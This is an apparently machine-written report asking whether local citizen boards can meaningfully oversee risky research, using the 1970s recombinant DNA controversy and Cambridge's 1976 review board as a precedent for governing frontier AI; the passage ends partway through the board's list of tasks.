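# Can local boards of ordinary citizens oversee risky frontier research?

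## Gene splicing, containment laboratories and the first public disputes

In local lay review of research, residents, most of them untrained in the science concerned, judge whether hazardous laboratory work may go on near their homes and under what conditions. The practice took shape in the United States in the 1970s, during a dispute over recombinant DNA (rDNA), which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. This technique is commonly called gene splicing.

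Three kinds of body grew out of that dispute and its aftermath, and they differ in who appoints them and what they can forbid. A city may convene a citizens' board for a single question, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1976. A research institution may have to run an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews the institution's experiments and includes a few outsiders. A city agency may issue permits that laboratories legally need to operate, as in Boston.

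*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* on the history of nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA (rDNA) and the polygraph, treats the rDNA episode as a precedent for democratic oversight of artificial intelligence. The strength of that precedent depends heavily on what the biologists were doing, what they feared, and who had to follow the resulting rules.

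### What the biologists did and what they feared

Besides its main chromosome, a bacterium often carries plasmids, which are small separate loops of DNA. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by Talbot, an official, describes how gene splicing uses them. A researcher removes plasmids from a bacterium and cuts them open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points. The researcher then cuts up DNA from another cell, such as a fly's, a frog's or a human's, in the same way. When the two are mixed in a test tube, some plasmids close up again with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. Back in a bacterium, such a plasmid multiplies with its host, and every daughter cell gets a copy. The addition is usually one gene or less, in a cell that already has thousands, so the result was not a hybrid creature, but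 the bacterium might now produce a substance it had never produced before. By 1983 researchers had used this method to make human insulin, growth hormone and interferon in bacteria.

The worry began with one planned experiment, which Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American biomedical research, describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard of the plan from Berg's student and telephoned Berg to object, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and SV40 can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Berg consulted other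 colleagues and postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

Some evidence about SV40 in people already existed, because a number of early polio vaccine lots had contained the virus. Scientists who met in January 1973 to review cancer viruses found no sign of a change in cancer rates among the several million recipients, though they thought a fuller study was needed. The finding was reassuring about the virus itself but offered little evidence about the effects of its genes inside a gut bacterium.

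By 1976 the list of feared harms had settled. *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976), in the Federation of American Scientists' Public Interest Report, gave as the simplest case a gene for antibiotic resistance passing into a strain that lacks it, so that penicillin stops working against a bacterium that causes pneumonia. An *E. coli* strain that had acquired the ability to cause disease would be worse. Genes from tumour viruses posed a particular difficulty because tumours can take decades to appear, so a strain carrying such genes might spread for years before anyone knew of the accident. Once an organism had escaped and established itself, nobody could recall it in the way that a manufacturer can recall a product.

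The counterargument came from ecology. A bacterium carrying genes it does not need will probably grow more slowly than its wild relatives, which will then displace it. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gave the example of a new strain that starts as 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural counterpart. It falls to one cell in a million after 207 generations, or about eight days if a generation takes an hour. NIH's staff also listed exceptions. A gene for drug resistance helps its carrier wherever people use the drug, and a gene for digesting an unusual nutrient helps wherever that nutrient is plentiful.

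NIH knew of no case in which the technique had created a dangerous organism, but it conceded that its confidence in the planned precautions "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because there was so little experience to go on. The scientists were all well informed, but they disagreed. The Federation described some molecular biologists who thought the dangers speculative and accepted rules only because the public might otherwise demand more, and others who believed that graded precautions would be enough. Still others saw real danger, and wanted researchers to switch from *E. coli* to an organism that does not live in people, or to move much of the work into high-security laboratories built for biological warfare research. The residents who took up the question in 1976 were therefore not opposing a settled expert view, which matters for the later argument about lay boards.

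In hindsight, the cautious side overestimated the risk. Experts at a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Talbot, writing after ten years of experiments in thousands of laboratories, reported no demonstrated hazard, but nobody had that record in 1976.

### Physical and biological containment

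Containment means measures that keep an organism in the laboratory. Physical containment relies on rooms, equipment and work practices. The first NIH rules defined four levels, P1 to P4, and biologists later used the names BSL-1 to BSL-4 (for "biosafety level") for the corresponding levels.

| Level | Kind of laboratory | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (later BSL-1) | An ordinary laboratory with open benches, like the one in which a hospital grows bacteria from patients | Staff disinfect work surfaces every day |
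| P2 (later BSL-2) | A similar room, with limited access while experiments run | Staff use a ventilated safety cabinet for steps that throw up a fine spray |
| P3 (later BSL-3) | A specially engineered laboratory, closed off from public corridors | Air flows inward from the corridor, so that germs do not drift out |
| P4 (later BSL-4) | A separate building or a sealed zone within one | Scientists handle organisms through glove ports in airtight cabinets and shower before they leave |

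Biological containment depends on the choice of organism rather than the design of the room. The researcher uses a bacterium, and a plasmid or virus to carry the new DNA, that survive poorly outside the laboratory. NIH graded this too. The lowest grade, EK1, meant using *E. coli* K-12, a strain laboratories had kept since the 1920s, with approved carriers. For EK2 and EK3, a laboratory had to weaken the strain further, for instance by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, or making it sensitive to sunlight and to bile acids in the gut. The laboratory then had to send NIH data on how well the strain survived.

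The two kinds of barrier complement each other, so using a safer organism could justify a laboratory with fewer physical safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They thought random DNA fragments from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, were the most likely to contain a virus that could infect people. They therefore recommended both a weakened host and the third of four levels of laboratory containment for such work. For most DNA from cold-blooded animals, they considered the second level sufficient if researchers used the safest host available. They acknowledged that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and that strict containment could reduce the chance of an escape but not eliminate it.

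A P3 laboratory does not need a remote site, so people who lived near a university also lived near its rDNA experiments. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology contrasts the wartime atomic bomb project, much of which took place in isolated areas, with rDNA work, which used benchtop equipment in ordinary city buildings.

### From the moratorium to the NIH Guidelines

At a Gordon research conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told colleagues about a restriction enzyme that could splice DNA from different sources. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had already used it to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Those still present on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

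Berg's committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in July 1974. The committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. The letter's eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer.

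The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and records that scientists universally observed it, though many protested. Time's *Doomsday* found the nearest parallel in 1939, when a few physicists urged colleagues to keep atomic data from the Germans. Unlike those physicists, who wanted to hold back publications, Berg's group wanted to hold back the experiments themselves.

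The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, including 16 journalists and four attorneys. Berg settled the invitation list, and David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told the audience on the first morning that they were there for their expertise or their involvement in the science. The participants agreed that most rDNA work should resume under graded containment, but that a few kinds of experiment should wait, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and of genes for toxins. People who lived near laboratories had no part in the decision. The meeting hardly needed them for technical questions, but the later disputes were about whether the participants alone had the right to decide how much risk to accept.

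NIH then turned the Asilomar principles into detailed rules. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, at first made up entirely of scientists, worked through three drafts. Many people wrote in to criticise an early draft, and most of them found it too lax. In February 1976 the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, took the proposal to a public meeting of a broader panel, with consultants in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. He issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, which gives some reason to think that the wider discussion had an effect.

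When NIH (1976) announced the Guidelines, it applied them to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and only expected that others would follow. The Congressional Research Service (1982) likewise describes the original version as binding only on research that NIH supported. The sanction for breaking the rules was the possible loss of grants, which threatened universities but not companies that had no grants. Other federal agencies soon adopted the Guidelines for the work they funded, but private firms were still not bound by them.

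Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford in July 1976 to make sure all sectors followed the Guidelines, and in 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to extend them to private industry. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on rDNA by the end of that year and heard more than 100 witnesses. They disagreed about so many provisions that, as Talbot records, no bill reached the floor of either chamber. NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme from 1980, and 51 had registered their biosafety committees by 1983.

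Towns and states began to regulate research that Congress had left unregulated. Princeton, Amherst, Waltham, Berkeley and Emeryville made the Guidelines mandatory within their borders, as did New York State and Maryland. Residents also argued over local rules in Ann Arbor, Bloomington, Madison and San Diego. In Cambridge, the quarrel was about whether rules that scientists and a funding agency had written were good enough for the people living nearby, and who was entitled to judge that. A gap in federal coverage does not explain this dispute, because the laboratories belonged to Harvard and MIT, which took federal money and so came under the Guidelines from the start. Yet the mayor opened a public hearing on the same evening that NIH announced the Guidelines.

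### Frontier AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Developers first train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. They then refine it for particular tasks, a stage called post-training, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements increasingly come from this stage. Testing takes place alongside this work. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions* mentions threat modelling (a search for weak points), capability evaluations (which probe a model for potentially dangerous behaviour) and incident reporting. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of any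 one does less damage.

Developers can release a technology in stages. Anthropic, an American AI company, at first let only a handful of organisations use one of its models because it judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it released a public version that blocks requests for help with hacking infrastructure or with sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It has kept the two tiers since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that anyone could use the September version of Claude Fable, while only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences could use Claude Mythos. Forlini's *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (2026) describes the updates to both in November, during a price war with OpenAI. The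 two companies' newest models currently top the capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares them with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and new models from Chinese developers.

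## What would count as meaningful oversight by a local lay board

In both gene splicing and frontier AI, researchers were the first to judge how dangerous their work was. A local lay board would take over part of that judgement. Many kinds of body involve residents, but only some can change what a laboratory does.

### Local, lay and oversight

A board is *local* if its members live in the town or city where the laboratory is and it answers to that town or city, through the council or health department, rather than to the institution or a national agency.

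*Lay* members have no professional expertise in the research under review. They may be expert in something else, so a physician or an engineer can be a lay judge of gene splicing. Lacking a degree does not by itself make someone lay. The sociologists Collins and Evans call "lay expertise" an oxymoron in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They argue that people who know a technical matter from long practice are experts, even if nobody has certified them, and that such people form small specialist groups rather than being spread through the population. By that standard, a technician who has grown bacteria for ten years is an expert on spills, while someone who lives across the street from the lab needs a ground other than expertise for a seat on the board.

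*Oversight* means a continuing power to find out what a laboratory is doing, set conditions and stop work that breaks them. It goes further than advice, which the laboratory may ignore, but stops short of management, since the board does not choose the experiments. Oversight is *meaningful* if the board can change what the laboratory does when the two disagree. A board might approve every application for years because the laboratory is careful or because the board has no way to refuse, so a list of approvals is little evidence of whether its oversight is meaningful.

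The best-known scale of citizens' power over public decisions comes from American anti-poverty programmes. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight forms of participation by how far citizens determine the result. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or cure the people who take part. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, citizens hear, speak and eventually advise, but officials keep the decision. Citizens gain power over the decision only on the top three rungs: partnership, where they negotiate on equal terms; delegated power, where they hold a majority or a veto; and citizen control, where they run the programme themselves.

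Oversight of a laboratory requires what Arnstein called partnership or delegated power. Cambridge already had some practice at this, since Arnstein listed it among the few cities where residents had won a dominant say over their Model Cities plan. But her scale measures only power, so a board could rank high on it without understanding its decisions.

### How a lay board differs from similar bodies

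Fung, in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, compares such bodies by who takes part, how they discuss and decide, and how their discussions connect with public action. Anyone can speak at a public hearing, but only for a few minutes, and officials decide afterwards. Arnstein counts this as consultation. Fiorino, who was an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, likewise thought individuals were unlikely to have real influence at a hearing. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, he called for sustained, face-to-face discussion.

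Members of a citizens' assembly, usually chosen by lot, study one question over several days or weekends, make recommendations and disband, so nobody remains to check whether the laboratory complies. The Cambridge board of 1976 also considered a single question and existed only briefly, although the city manager picked its members. The standing committee that followed it comes closer to oversight as this report defines it.

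The "science court" was a rival idea from the same years. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces it to a 1967 article by Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought scientific advisory committees often had members with preconceived ideas and too little accountability to the public. He wanted to separate questions of scientific fact from political and moral ones, and the judges of fact from the advocates. A presidential task force worked out a procedure in 1976. According to *Science Court Experiment*, a summary of the proposal, scientists would argue the disputed facts before scientifically trained judges from other fields and face something like cross-examination. The court would then report on the facts without recommending any action.

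A lay board does almost the reverse, since its members are untrained in the science and they say what should happen. One critic quoted by Jurs called the science court "profoundly naïve", and others found it authoritarian. Its supporters hoped to try it on a dispute over a power line in Minnesota, but political backing had faded by then and nobody ran a full-scale test. The science court's weakness as an alternative to a lay board is that the Cambridge dispute was only partly about facts. Two scientists who agreed on the chance of an escape could still disagree about whether Cambridge should bear that risk.

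An expert advisory panel, such as NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in its first years, has knowledge that a lay board lacks, but its members usually come from the profession whose work they review. A company ethics board depends on the company. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them first. Some companies give outsiders legal powers. Anthropic, for example, has a trust that elects some of its directors, but Anthropic wrote the trust's terms, and local residents have no part in it.

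### The argument and the tests

The argument for a local lay board has five premises:

1. People exposed to a risk have a claim to a say in it.
2. Researchers have an interest in proceeding, so their judgement alone is not enough.
3. Informed lay people can judge whether safeguards are adequate.
4. A local body can get the facts and enforce its decision.
5. It can stay independent over time.

If all five premises hold, a local lay board can oversee risky research meaningfully. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons for wanting such a board. The other three are claims that it can work, and they give five tests for any actual board. Premise 3 gives the test of competence. Premise 4 gives two tests, information and authority, because a city may have the power to close a laboratory without knowing what goes on inside, or may know but be unable to act. Premise 5 gives independence and durability, which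 are also separate tests because an honest committee may still run out of members.

| Test | The board passes if | The board fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | It can demand records, visit the laboratory and learn of accidents promptly | It knows only what the institution chooses to present |
| Competence | Members can question rival experts, follow the answers and give reasons for their decision | Members defer to the most eminent witness, or refuse whatever sounds frightening |
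| Authority | The laboratory needs its consent, or a city agency or court will enforce its conditions | The laboratory can go ahead after a refusal |
| Independence | Members can refuse the institution at no cost to their jobs, funds or seats | The institution controls the appointments, or members come to treat its success as their own aim |
| Durability | New members, money and inspections keep coming after the newspapers lose interest | Seats stay empty and the rules lapse |

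A board with elected members can still lack the competence it needs, as a case from Arnstein shows. At a Model Cities meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, residents discussed a plan for six small playgrounds. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, and several black representatives objected that four of the six would go to the white half. A city official replied with a long technical account of available land and costs per square foot. Most of the residents plainly did not understand it, but they endorsed his plan, although federal observers could see that fairer options existed. In Philadelphia, by contrast, a residents' council negotiated a contract worth more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and other technical staff. A lay board can therefore hire some of the competence its members lack, provided the experts work for the board and not for the laboratory.

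A sixth question is whether the board makes decisions better, because a board that passes every earlier test may still choose badly, for instance by forbidding harmless work. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, a study of how government should inform decisions about hazards, adopts three reasons for public participation that Fiorino set out in 1990. The normative reason is that democracy requires participation. The substantive reason is that participation improves decisions, because residents may know things that specialists miss. The instrumental reason is that people accept a decision more readily if they helped to make it. Only the substantive reason depends on better decisions, so evidence for the other two does not show that a board decides well.

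The National Academies found little systematic knowledge of which forms of participation work, because agencies that had tried them rarely reported the results. They also warned that a fuller account of a risk does not necessarily lead to a better decision, and that longer deliberation costs money and may help those who profit from delay.

The evidence about acceptance is better. Fiorino cites a survey of five Massachusetts towns in which offers of compensation had almost no effect on residents' willingness to take a hazardous waste plant. A proposal to let local officials and citizens inspect the plant regularly changed opinion most. Residents evidently wanted some control, but their answers cannot show that inspections would have made the plant safer. Officials may not even be asking whether participation improves safety. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed professionals who organise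 participation in environmental policy, and they mostly gave instrumental and legal reasons for it.

### Who is exposed

In the spring of 1976 the MIT chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, surveyed 150 laboratory technicians, graduate students and others. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that the survey drew attention to poor training, a lack of clean places to eat and the absence of an occupational health service. Technicians are the most exposed to an experiment's risks, which gives them a strong claim to a say, but they would be awkward members of an independent board because they work for the institution under review. Long practice may also make them experts rather than laypeople. A lay board can still call them as witnesses, as the Cambridge board did.

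The substantive case for participation depends on facts about a laboratory's neighbourhood that a national committee grading experiments by organism would have no reason to look for. Science for the People warned that the exhaust from Harvard's planned P3 laboratory would blow towards a daycare centre. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, talked more about the sewers, which overflowed into the Charles River, where he had fished as a boy. His concern was reasonable. When the biotechnology company Biogen planned a laboratory in East Cambridge in 1980, the reconvened citizens' board learned that many nearby buildings relied on wooden sewer pipes that were more than a century old and notorious for leaking into basements. Nobody could yet say whether the laboratory would be connected to them.

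Scheffler argues that the council's lasting contribution was to make gene splicing a matter of municipal public health. Until then, people had discussed it as a general danger to humanity or as a workplace hazard. The change mattered legally because Massachusetts towns already had broad powers over causes of sickness within their borders.

Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's Committee on Biohazards, thought Cambridge was the wrong unit for considering the risk. People came to Harvard from all over every day, he said, and if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". In Scheffler's account he was trying to play down questions about residents' safety, but his point is a serious objection to a purely local claim to oversight. If an infection can spread without limit, someone in Cambridge may be only a little more exposed than someone in Chicago, and Cambridge has no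 right to accept the risk on Chicago's behalf. Harvard had no right to do so either, since its committee represented neither city.

There is good reason to let a town add to national safeguards but not waive them. When a town approves risky research, it exposes outsiders who had no vote to the hazard. Refusing the research creates no new hazard for outsiders, though they may lose benefits such as insulin made by bacteria, which stood to help diabetics everywhere. The Cambridge ordinance of 1977 added to the national safeguards in this way. It required strict conformity with the NIH Guidelines and also prohibited P4 research, which the Guidelines allowed.

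Branton's point also supports national regulation, and for an organism that spreads easily I think it is the best argument there is.

A national agency answers to far more of the people at risk, and one town's refusal may only move the work to another town. Premise 1 still holds in a weaker form, which is that residents have a claim to share in the decision. That claim is strongest where the hazard is local, as with drains and exhaust air.

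Another objection is that residents already have a say through the people they elect. *Public Deliberation In Age Of Direct Citizen Participation* sets out the case for representative government, which is that it shields decisions from uninformed opinion and does not rely on citizens having the time or interest to study an issue. This argument is stronger against a referendum than against a board, because a board's few members can take months over a question. In Cambridge, the elected council also kept the final vote, though it did not appoint the board's members directly.

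Exposed people may also care about things that a risk estimate omits. *Public participation in hazard management* (1991) reports that professionals judge hazards mainly by expected losses over time, while the public gives more weight to long-term effects, unfair siting and lack of personal control. In *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis*, Fiorino (1989) describes people who worry more about a nearby waste plant than about radon, a natural radioactive gas, in their homes, although the radon is more dangerous. He argues that they are not being irrational, because they are applying different criteria. If he is right, an expert cannot settle the matter by counting expected deaths. However, a board using those criteria may spend its effort on the smaller hazard.

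### The case for self-regulation

Self-regulation had a respectable record by 1976. Another biologist saw the danger in Berg's SV40 experiment when hardly anyone outside the field could have known of it. Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, gives the organisers of Asilomar full credit for what followed. Dworkin, a law professor who spoke at the meeting, points out that they had halted their own work, invited their opponents and risked their colleagues' anger. He finds it hard to believe that any of them was better off for it. The meeting could also influence research abroad in a way no city council could, because 52 of its 134 scientists came from other countries and could encourage the same restraint at home.

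Some scientists feared that outside control would spread. Sidney Udenfriend, who directed the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology and sat on NIH's advisory committee, predicted "brush fires" if communities began deciding on biohazards, since non-scientists might go on to question other research. Park and Thacher (1977) quote him in *Dealing With Experts* as an example of professional resistance. But the worry has some substance, because a board that has stopped one kind of experiment may later try to stop others that aren't dangerous.

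Dworkin still rejected Asilomar as a model. Its participants had no power to bind anyone, and he thought giving such a meeting legal force would be a mistake, because scientists had no special skill in the economic and ethical parts of the decision. His experience there supports this view. Specialists in law and policy were outnumbered about thirty-five to one and got most of their time only on the last evening. His warning that the scientists might be liable for injuries impressed them most. The next morning they received a 2,500-word statement at half past eight and had to finish voting on it by noon. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were railroading the group.

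His other two objections concern trust and timing. Scientists who write the rules for scientists can be accused of protecting their own interests, and they cannot refute the accusation even when they have acted well. The scientists at Asilomar also met too late to ask whether anyone should do the research at all, because the technique already existed and had generated excitement. The timing objection applies at least as strongly to a local board. Cambridge took up the question sixteen months after Asilomar, when Harvard already had plans for its laboratory.

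Park and Thacher, writing in the magazine of Science for the People, go further and argue that many scientists' careers depend on exploiting a discovery quickly, through publications, appointments and eventually a way into business, so they personally face a different balance of benefit and risk from most working people. The incentive is real, but the evidence that it distorted judgement is mixed. The scientists at Asilomar proposed restrictions that later looked excessive, and several Harvard biologists opposed their own university's laboratory. One of them, Carroll Williams, said he would move his offices if Harvard built it.

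Premise 2 requires only the modest claim that people with a stake in the answer should not be its sole judges. Residents also have a stake. The Cambridge board reported that the "empathy factor" (concern that the universities might lose funds or researchers) was never an issue in its deliberations. Scheffler rightly presents this as a counterweight to the scientists' own interests. But losing funds or researchers is a real harm that somebody has to weigh.

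The researchers' interest also does not show that the outside judges must be lay people. Scientists from another field could do the job, as in the science court, and so could a national regulator that, unlike NIH, did not also fund the research. The case for lay judges rests on premise 1 and on the claim that they can do the work competently.

According to Collins and Evans, science studies had shown that certified experts alone should not make technical decisions in public life, but had not shown how far public participation should extend. They would limit it by separating expertise from political rights. Residents have a right to a say in whether a risk is worth taking, but having that right doesn't mean they know how long *E. coli* K-12 survives in a sewer. Harvey Brooks, whose work Fiorino reviews, doubted that anyone could separate the technical and political parts of such disputes so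 cleanly. He wanted experts and generalists to work through them together, perhaps in something like a jury.

The disagreement is over the word "adequate" in premise 3. To call a P3 laboratory adequate, a board must accept an estimate of how often organisms will escape and decide whether that is too often. Residents can decide how often is too often without scientific training, but they need a way to tell a good estimate from a bad one.

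## Lay competence and the Cambridge board of 1976

The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board (CERB) is the main case for premise 3, that informed lay people can judge whether safeguards are adequate. In the second half of 1976, the board studied whether P3 gene-splicing research at Harvard and MIT might harm public health in the city. None of its members worked in molecular biology, and the experts who testified contradicted one another. The board still agreed on an answer, and scientists on both sides of the dispute respected its work.

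### Harvard's laboratory and the council hearings

On 19 February 1976 Harvard placed a short notice in the classified pages of the Cambridge Chronicle. According to Scheffler, it announced a public meeting about a grant to "renovate" space for research on animal cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids. It did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, wanted to use $500,000 from NIH to turn two rooms into a P3 laboratory, according to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, Leber's (2025) history of the dispute and of the archive that MIT built around it.

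Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, among them Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. Worried scientists invited Barbara Ackermann, a city councillor, to watch a Harvard committee review it. On 8 June the Boston Phoenix, a local weekly, put the story on its cover under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard". The city manager saw no reason for the city to step in, because nobody had raised a health issue.

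Harvard approved the laboratory anyway. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard professor who wanted the research to proceed, thought critics had "grossly exaggerated" the hazards. But he admitted, in The Harvard Crimson's *Rosovsky Approves DNA Research Lab*, that "there are very few facts" and that his own view was an interpretation of them. The night before that article appeared, the councillors had ordered a public hearing, and they would have to choose between competing interpretations.

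The hearings took place on 23 June and 7 July and ran past midnight. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a film of the proceedings, opens with Mayor Vellucci telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", by which he meant abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. Some councillors knew very little about the subject. In recordings in the Distillations podcast episode *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), Vellucci asks whether everyone in the room has *E. coli* inside them, which they did. Councillor Saundra Graham asks why a scientific dispute has come before politicians "who are known to make crazy decisions".

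Laypeople could still ask good questions. Ptashne opened by stating that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. Councillor David Clem asked what he would do if one did. Ptashne replied that the probability was extraordinarily low, less than the risk of walking across the street, and Clem told him, "You haven't answered my question." Clem was right, and he didn't need to know any molecular biology to notice that Ptashne had talked about the odds of an accident instead of the response to one.

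Clem later explained that he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked at how NIH had produced its rules. He asked Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar, whether she believed in civilian control of the military. He meant that people with an interest in an activity should not both promote and regulate it. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT who opposed the plan, compared the Guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. These are good reasons to want a second opinion, but they don't show whether a P3 laboratory is safe, because a committee with a stake in the research may still write sound rules.

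Vellucci handled the disagreement among experts less well. He said that since Nobel laureates were contradicting one another, he would side with "those that disagree". Under that rule, a single dissenter could stop any research. He also wanted a guarantee of zero risk, which no laboratory can give. Some residents also reasoned poorly. Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, that people saw the scientists' willingness to hold back as a sign that something was wrong. If the public reasons like that, it will penalize researchers for being open about a possible hazard.

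After the testimony, Vellucci proposed stopping all recombinant DNA work in the city for at least two years. Ptashne protested that almost every experiment in his department would have to stop, including many that nobody had ever called dangerous. On 7 July the council instead voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium and a review board.

Accounts differ on what the moratorium covered. Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), published that autumn, complained that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments and did not affect research already under way at both universities. The complaint is better evidence, because the group wanted a wider ban and would hardly have overlooked one. Time likewise described a pause in P3 research that Harvard and MIT agreed to at the council's request. According to The Harvard Crimson's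 *Testing 'God's Law'*, the council later extended the three-month moratorium by another three months. In January 1977 Vellucci asked for 90 more days and got 30, which brought the total to about seven months.

Science for the People also complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers at both hearings, including the opponents. If so, one party to the dispute had chosen its own critics, and a board that wanted to judge fairly would have to find its own witnesses.

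### Who sat on the board

The council left the appointments to the city manager, James Sullivan, who explained his choices in the City of Cambridge's letter of 6 August 1976. Some people had urged him to combine supporters and opponents of the research with a few neutral citizens. He refused because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Cramer reports in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* that he called this arrangement a "debating society" at a press conference. Others had wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists. Sullivan rejected that too, because the matter had arisen from a dispute among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones "who did not have preconceived views on the subject".

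Sullivan's case against a scientific panel is sound as far as it goes. But he went on to conclude that ordinary citizens would be unbiased, and people who have not yet formed a view may just be easier to persuade. His board would hear from both camps, so advocates could still sway undecided members, which was the risk he saw in the debating society. They would do it as witnesses rather than as fellow members.

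He named nine people:

| Member | Background in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Francis Comunale, first chair | Physician and the city's health commissioner |
| Daniel Hayes, vice-chair, later chair | Businessman, former mayor and councillor |
| John Brusch | Physician certified in infectious diseases |
| Constance Hughes | Public health nurse and social worker |
| Mary Lucille Banach | Nun, secretary to a hospital's board of directors |
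| Sheldon Krimsky | Associate director of an urban and environmental policy programme at Tufts University |
| William LeMessurier | Structural engineer |
| Cornelia Wheeler | Former councillor who had chaired the health and hospitals committee |
| Mary Nicoloro | Member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee and director of a family services agency |

Later writers give the number of board members as seven, eight or nine. Nine people were appointed, but only eight had votes, because Comunale gave his up over a possible conflict of interest, as Park and Thacher report. They count as many women as men on the board, which is true only if he is left out. The figure of seven, found in both Distillations and Cambridge Day, does not match Sullivan's list.

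None of the board's nine members did biological research, so all were laypeople on gene splicing itself. But the board also had to judge whether bacteria might escape from a building and whether they would make people ill if they did. Its members included a specialist in infectious diseases and a public health nurse, who would have known a good deal about the second question, and a structural engineer, who could read the plans of a laboratory. Two others had sat on the city council. Cambridge Day mentions a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, but most members had professional training or long experience of public business.

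So the case tests a panel of capable, well-connected residents handpicked by one official, not a random sample of the city. Sullivan also did not exclude every partisan. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, which was campaigning against the research. Krimsky's presence makes it harder to call the board neutral, but it also makes the unanimous vote to proceed more impressive.

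### How the board learned and decided

King had told the council that the choice of pipette was a scientific question, while whether to do the research at all was a question of social policy. Sullivan gave the board something in between. It was to consider whether P3 research on recombinant DNA in Cambridge "may have any adverse effect on public health". He set six tasks:

1. Review the NIH decision to release the Guidelines.
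2. Review methods of physical and biological containment, including but not limited to those that NIH recommended.
3. Review how anyone would check that laboratories followed the required procedures.
4. Review how anyone would check the physical safeguards.
5. Review the plans for accidents such as a fire.
6. Advise the health commissioner on what it found.

A careful outsider can do most of this work. Someone with no training in microbiology can find out whether a laboratory has a fire plan and who inspects its air system.

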